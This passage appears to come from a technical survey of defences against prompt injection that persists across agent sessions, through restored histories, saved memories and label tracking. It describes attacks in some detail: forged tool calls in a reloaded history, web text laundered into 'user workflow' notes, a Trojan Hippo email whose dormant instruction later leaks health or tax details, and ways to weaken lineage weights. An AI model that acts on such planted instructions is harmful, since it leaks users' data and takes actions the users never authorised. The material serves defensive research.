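Saved notes can also carry secrets into a new session. If Monday's session had read private code and saved a note that mentioned a salary, the note should have the label (T, team). If the harness loaded it as trusted and public instead, both the "confidentiality only" and the "either" policy would let Tuesday's session repeat the salary in a reply to an issue.

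### Restored histories

Many applications save a conversation and reload it later so that the user can continue where she stopped. The restored history puts old text into the new context and affects what the agent treats as having already happened.

Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, a guidance page for developers who use the toolkit, warns that an agent treats its message history as trusted input. The history contains records of tool calls and results as well as text. Someone who can alter it can insert a forged tool result, which influences the model's next step. In the toolkit's Python version, if the last message in the history contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool immediately, without calling the model, so someone who forges that message chooses both the tool and its arguments.

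Strands Agents recommends loading only histories that the application produced itself and stored where nobody else can write. If an application must accept a history from outside, it should remove tool calls from the end until the last message has none. This prevents those calls from running immediately, but forged results and planted text elsewhere in the history still reach the model.

Secure storage shows that a conversation history is authentic, but its contents may still be harmful because they can include an issue filed by a stranger. The harness therefore has to save the context label with the history and restore both.

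### Forking and clearing in the LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives exact rules for resets in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. A program has one current conversation with a model, and that conversation has a label. When the program sends text to the model, the conversation's label rises to include the text's label. Two operations can remove text from the conversation.

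**Fork** runs part of a program on a temporary copy of the conversation. When that part finishes, the interpreter restores the original conversation and its label, and returns the result with a separate label. In one example, a program adds an explanation of how to extract postcodes to the conversation, then forks it for each of three addresses. Each fork contains the explanation but not the other two addresses. A harness could handle issues from strangers the same way.

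**Clear** empties the conversation. The new label is *pc*, the label of the decisions that brought the program to this point, and the interpreter permits the operation only if

*pc* ⊑ the conversation's label before clearing

If a fixed program clears the conversation after every issue, no restricted data has influenced the decision to clear it, so the empty conversation gets the lowest label. If the program clears a secret conversation only when a secret condition is true, the empty conversation stays secret because its emptiness reveals the condition. If the program tries to clear a public conversation based on a secret condition, the interpreter stops the program, because an observer could learn the condition by seeing whether the conversation was cleared.

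An agent therefore can't remove the untrusted label by clearing its own conversation. Code that a model writes carries at least the label of the conversation that produced it. If a model has read a hostile page and then writes code that clears the conversation, *pc* is untrusted and so is the empty conversation. For the new conversation to be trusted, the decision to reset has to come from something the page didn't influence, such as the harness's fixed program or the user.

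Neither operation changes the labels of data outside the conversation. If the program saved a summary of the issue in a variable, the summary is still untrusted after the reset, and sending it to the model makes the new conversation untrusted. Under these rules, Tuesday's session would start with the label (U, everyone). A program can also fork a conversation and clear the copy to get a quarantined model like the one in the Dual LLM pattern.

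### What the theorem says about a reset

Garby and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove noninterference for every program in the calculus, including programs that run code written by the model. The theorem compares probabilities and has to allow for programs that never finish.

Take two starting states that differ only in data an observer may not see. Let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that the program finishes with an outcome that looks like *q* to that observer. The theorem guarantees that some function *ω* satisfies

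*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every *q*, with the values of *ω* adding up to at most 1

If the program always finishes, *μ* and *ν* each add up to 1, so both must equal *ω* and the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, the statistical distance between *μ* and *ν* is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if the program fails to finish 4% of the time in each case, the distance is at most 4%.

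For integrity, the observer sees only trusted results. Suppose an agent reads a hostile issue, its fixed program clears the conversation, and the agent goes on to other work. By the theorem, the issue can't then change the probability of any trusted result, except within the small allowance for runs that don't finish, including runs that the policy stops.

That allowance matters when something restarts the program. CaMeL retries programs that fail, but its retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each attempt therefore starts without the previous attempt's labels, even though it depends on that attempt's error messages. CaMeL censors these messages, but whether the policy blocked an attempt still reveals one bit of information about the data. Garby and colleagues point out that repeated retries could reveal an entire secret, one bit at a time.

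In their own agent, Randori, the model writes a program and tests and repairs it on simulated tools until it works, and only then runs it with real tools and data. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, repeated three times, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 75% when not under attack, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The confidence intervals on task completion are wide because there are few tasks.

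Some of that success depends on endorsement. Randori's model can mark values for endorsement when it writes the program, before it sees any untrusted text. Without this option, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Both successful attacks used endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't release secrets, which limits the damage.

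The calculus treats all tools and data sources as parts of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. The theorem covers a note that stays in a labelled variable, but not one that a harness writes to a database and later loads without its label.

### Memory that loses its source

Many agents save conversations only as short notes written by a model, a step known as consolidation. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* that these notes often keep an outsider's suggestion but drop its source. In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a particular workflow whenever it sets up a monitor, and the saved note describes this as the user's own workflow. This gives the page's author the user's authority, and nothing in the note looks like an attack.

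The tests had two stages. First, an agent read outside material and a model wrote notes about it. Later, during another task, the agent retrieved the notes and could take a risky action, such as making a purchase or sending an email. The user had confirmed the action in the legitimate cases, but in the malicious cases neither the user's request nor a recorded confirmation authorised it. The models that wrote the notes were small, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and are now old.

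The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often each defence blocked a legitimate action. Qwen2.5 14B wrote the notes for the first three rows.

| Test | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, content filter | Legitimate actions blocked by filter | Attacks, firewall | Legitimate actions blocked by firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cases | 93.3% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cases with evasive wording | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
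| Cases based on AgentDojo | 49.0% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Web server with real state changes | 100% | 30.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Attack success rates can understate the problem. When the smaller Qwen2.5 3B wrote the notes, only 8.3% of the AgentDojo-based attacks succeeded, but 99.0% of the notes presented outside content as the user's history or an established procedure. Such a note could still cause harm in a later task where it is relevant.

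A larger model didn't solve the problem. With Llama 3.3 70B and no defence, notes derived from 1,046 scenarios led to the attacker's action every time. Asking a model to work out where a note came from didn't help either. A strict version of this check blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks.

### Memory may inform but not authorise

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a firewall that lets an agent use outside information without letting that information justify a risky action. The platform, not the model, records the source of each note. Sources have six levels of authority, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. For a claim *q* in a note, the rule is

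authority(*q*) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support *q*

When a summary combines the user's words with a web page, a claim that came from the page can't gain the user's authority. Only a recorded decision by the platform, limited to a particular user, target and kind of action, can raise a claim's authority.

Before each tool call, ordinary code identifies the notes that support it. It looks for explicit references to notes, then compares the call's arguments, such as accounts, files and web addresses, with the targets recorded for each note. If several notes match, the one with the least authority counts. The call then needs a minimum level:

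| Action | Minimum authority |
|---|---|
| Reading | External |
| Navigating | User history |
| Causing an outside effect, purchasing or changing credentials | User-confirmed |

The firewall needs both a record of the source and a check before the call. When Xu and colleagues looked for signs of the source only after an ordinary summary, the attack success rate stayed at 86.7% in a test with Qwen2.5 3B, because the summary had already dropped the source. When they told the model to mention sources in its notes but didn't check calls, 96.7% of attacks succeeded. Checking calls without reliable source records stopped the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action in that test.

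The zeros in the last two columns of the first table follow almost directly from the design, which requires the user's confirmation for every risky action. All of the legitimate cases had that confirmation and none of the attacks did. The tests therefore don't show how often an agent in daily use would have to ask for confirmation. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure how people respond to repeated requests.

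Some errors in the records block legitimate actions, while others let attacks through. When a fifth of the sources were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. When Xu and colleagues forged a tenth of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they understated the risk of a tenth of the actions, 11.2% did.

The firewall is less certain to stop Tuesday's announcement. The developer asked for the announcement herself, and the false note affects only its content. To stop it, the firewall would have to connect the build settings with the note. If it checked only the announcement's destination, her request would seem to authorise the whole call.

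### MemLineage's signed family tree

A source label, such as those NeuroTaint carries across sessions, is only as reliable as its storage. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) protects such labels with cryptographic signatures and records which earlier entries each new memory entry came from.

When an agent saves an entry, MemLineage stores the entry's author, trust level and parents, which are the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. The whole record is signed with the author's key, so changing the trust level later invalidates the signature. MemLineage also adds a fingerprint of each entry to an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a deletion notice to the log and leaves the original fingerprint in place, so nobody can rewrite the history without detection.

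Signatures alone don't prevent laundering. If an agent summarises a hostile document, the agent wrote the summary, so its signature is valid. The signature shows who wrote the entry but not what influenced it, so MemLineage also needs the entry's parents.

Each link from a parent *p* to a new entry *c* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the entry. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a derived entry gets

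trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*

where *τ* is a chosen threshold. Ouyang and Hou proved that an untrusted mark survives any number of summaries as long as every link along the way exceeds *τ*. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, the harness checks the entries behind it and refuses if any of them descends from an external source. The agent can still use such entries to answer questions.

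One test closely resembles the developer's two days. In the first session, an agent summarises an outside vendor's document and saves the summary. In the second, it retrieves only the summary and is about to send an email. The table compares MemLineage to signatures alone and to two simpler designs. One withholds memories, and the other restricts everything in a context containing untrusted data.

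| Defence | Label of the summary | Result in session two |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trusted | Email sent |
| Signatures only | Trusted | Email sent |
| MemLineage | External | Email refused |
| Memories withheld | Trusted | No email proposed |
| Whole context restricted | External | Email refused |

Ouyang and Hou scripted the agent's behaviour in this test and in their main comparison, where signatures alone stopped one of three attacks and MemLineage stopped all three. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they can't show how often real agents would leak. With live models, the agent sent the email in 5 of 20 undefended runs on GPT-5.3 Codex and 2 of 10 on GPT-5.4 mini. It never sent the email under MemLineage, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 16% for Codex and 28% for mini.

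### What lineage costs and where it fails

MemLineage's computation takes negligible time, at 0.21 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.72 milliseconds to check eight retrieved entries. Using a second model to estimate the weights adds a model call to every write.

Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted data. Restricting the whole context blocked all 13. Checking the source of each argument allowed 9 of them, in some cases by replacing an attacker's value with a trusted one. For example, if an untrusted note changed the recipient of a payment, the harness could restore the recipient from the trusted bill. It refused the action when only external evidence was available.

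The threshold creates a more serious weakness. If no parent exceeds *τ*, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted, so missing evidence makes an entry look safe. Ouyang and Hou demonstrate three ways this can happen with *τ* at 0.3:

- The agent saves a summary without recording any parent.
- The hostile parent gets a weight of only 0.2, while trusted parents get high weights.
- A chain of summaries gradually weakens the estimates. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

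Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids the last two problems but, like a context label, it also marks entries that used nothing from the hostile document. An operator can deal with missing parents by refusing any sensitive action based on an entry that has none. But an instruction the user saved directly has no parents either. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, this stricter setting blocked a legitimate email that the user had asked the agent to remember.

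Recorded parents could also help clean up after an attack. If the agent has used Monday's note to write others, deleting that note isn't enough, but a harness could follow the recorded links to find the rest. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found that they concentrate more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or deleting it.

### Four memory defences under attack

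*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) tests memory defences against an attacker who adapts. The attacker sends one email to a user whose assistant can read mail, send mail and remember past sessions. If the attack works, the assistant stores the attacker's instruction in memory. The instruction has no visible effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as health or taxes, when the assistant sends the details to the attacker.

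An automated search improved the email for each combination of subject, memory type and defence, and the researchers then tested the best version on new cases. They used two models that newer ones have since replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini, and four types of memory:

- **List:** the agent maintains a list of facts, and the harness loads all of it each time.
- **Extracted facts:** a second model selects facts from each conversation and stores them for later search.
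- **Search:** the harness retrieves relevant pieces of old conversations.
- **Long context:** old conversations stay in the context until they no longer fit.

The attack succeeded about as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions as it did immediately after the email. The success rate varied considerably with the order of the sessions in between, but it did not decline steadily.

Das and colleagues compared four defences. One stores only what the user says. Another stops saving memories once a session has read the inbox. A third cuts each memory to 80 characters, which tends to separate an instruction from the condition that triggers it. The fourth carries taint through memory with these rules:

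1. A session becomes tainted when it reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. It stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new memory gets the session's current label.
4. The harness blocks all outgoing email from a tainted session.

This stops the attack. The agent saved the attacker's instruction after reading the inbox, so the memory is tainted. The instruction can affect a later session only if the agent retrieves it, and retrieving it taints that session, which blocks the email.

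The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Each cell shows attack success, then the average share of legitimate tasks completed across seven task types. A dash means the defence doesn't apply.

| Defence | List | Extracted facts | Search | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%; 74% | 80%; 94% | 85%; 99% | 100%; 86% |
| Only the user's words | – | 10%; 76% | 5%; 89% | 5%; 75% |
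| No saving after reading the inbox | 0%; 54% | 5%; 66% | 5%; 71% | 0%; 57% |
| 80-character limit | 85%; 59% | 20%; 79% | 30%; 89% | – |
| Taint carried through memory | 0%; 51% | 0%; 65% | 0%; 71% | 0%; 57% |

With GPT-5 mini, attacks succeeded 15% to 85% of the time without a defence. Every defence reduced this to zero, except that 15% of attacks still succeeded when the length limit was used with search-based memory.

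With search-based memory, two of the defences leave the agent completing 71% of tasks, but they make different tasks impossible. One stops the agent from saving memories after it reads the inbox, so it forgets even what the user tells it later in that session. With the other, which carries taint through memory, the agent remembers these things but can't reply to an email it has just read, even when the user dictates the reply. Storing only the user's words affects fewer kinds of task, since the agent mainly loses its own earlier suggestions. On tasks that depend on those suggestions, completion with search-based memory fell from 95% to 25%.

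The length limit, the only defence here that relies on making the attack harder to write, was the least effective. It gave the list no protection on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the search found instructions that worked within 80 characters.

Even with no memory, 5% of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded when the agent had no defence, perhaps because the email was still in the inbox and the agent read it again. The taint rules cover that route too, because they apply to inbox reads in every session.

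Carrying taint through memory also brings label creep into later sessions. An email assistant reads the inbox in most of its sessions, so most of what it saves will be tainted. If the harness always loads the full memory list, a single tainted entry would block outgoing email in every later session until someone removed or endorsed it. With search-based memory, only sessions that retrieve a tainted entry lose the ability to send email.

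A harness could lessen this drawback by leaving tainted entries out of sessions that need to send something, but an agent writing to a customer would then not remember what the customer's last email said. Alternatively, the harness could load the entry and ask the user to either approve the exact outgoing message or endorse the entry. The user may not be able to tell from the entry's wording that a stranger suggested it.
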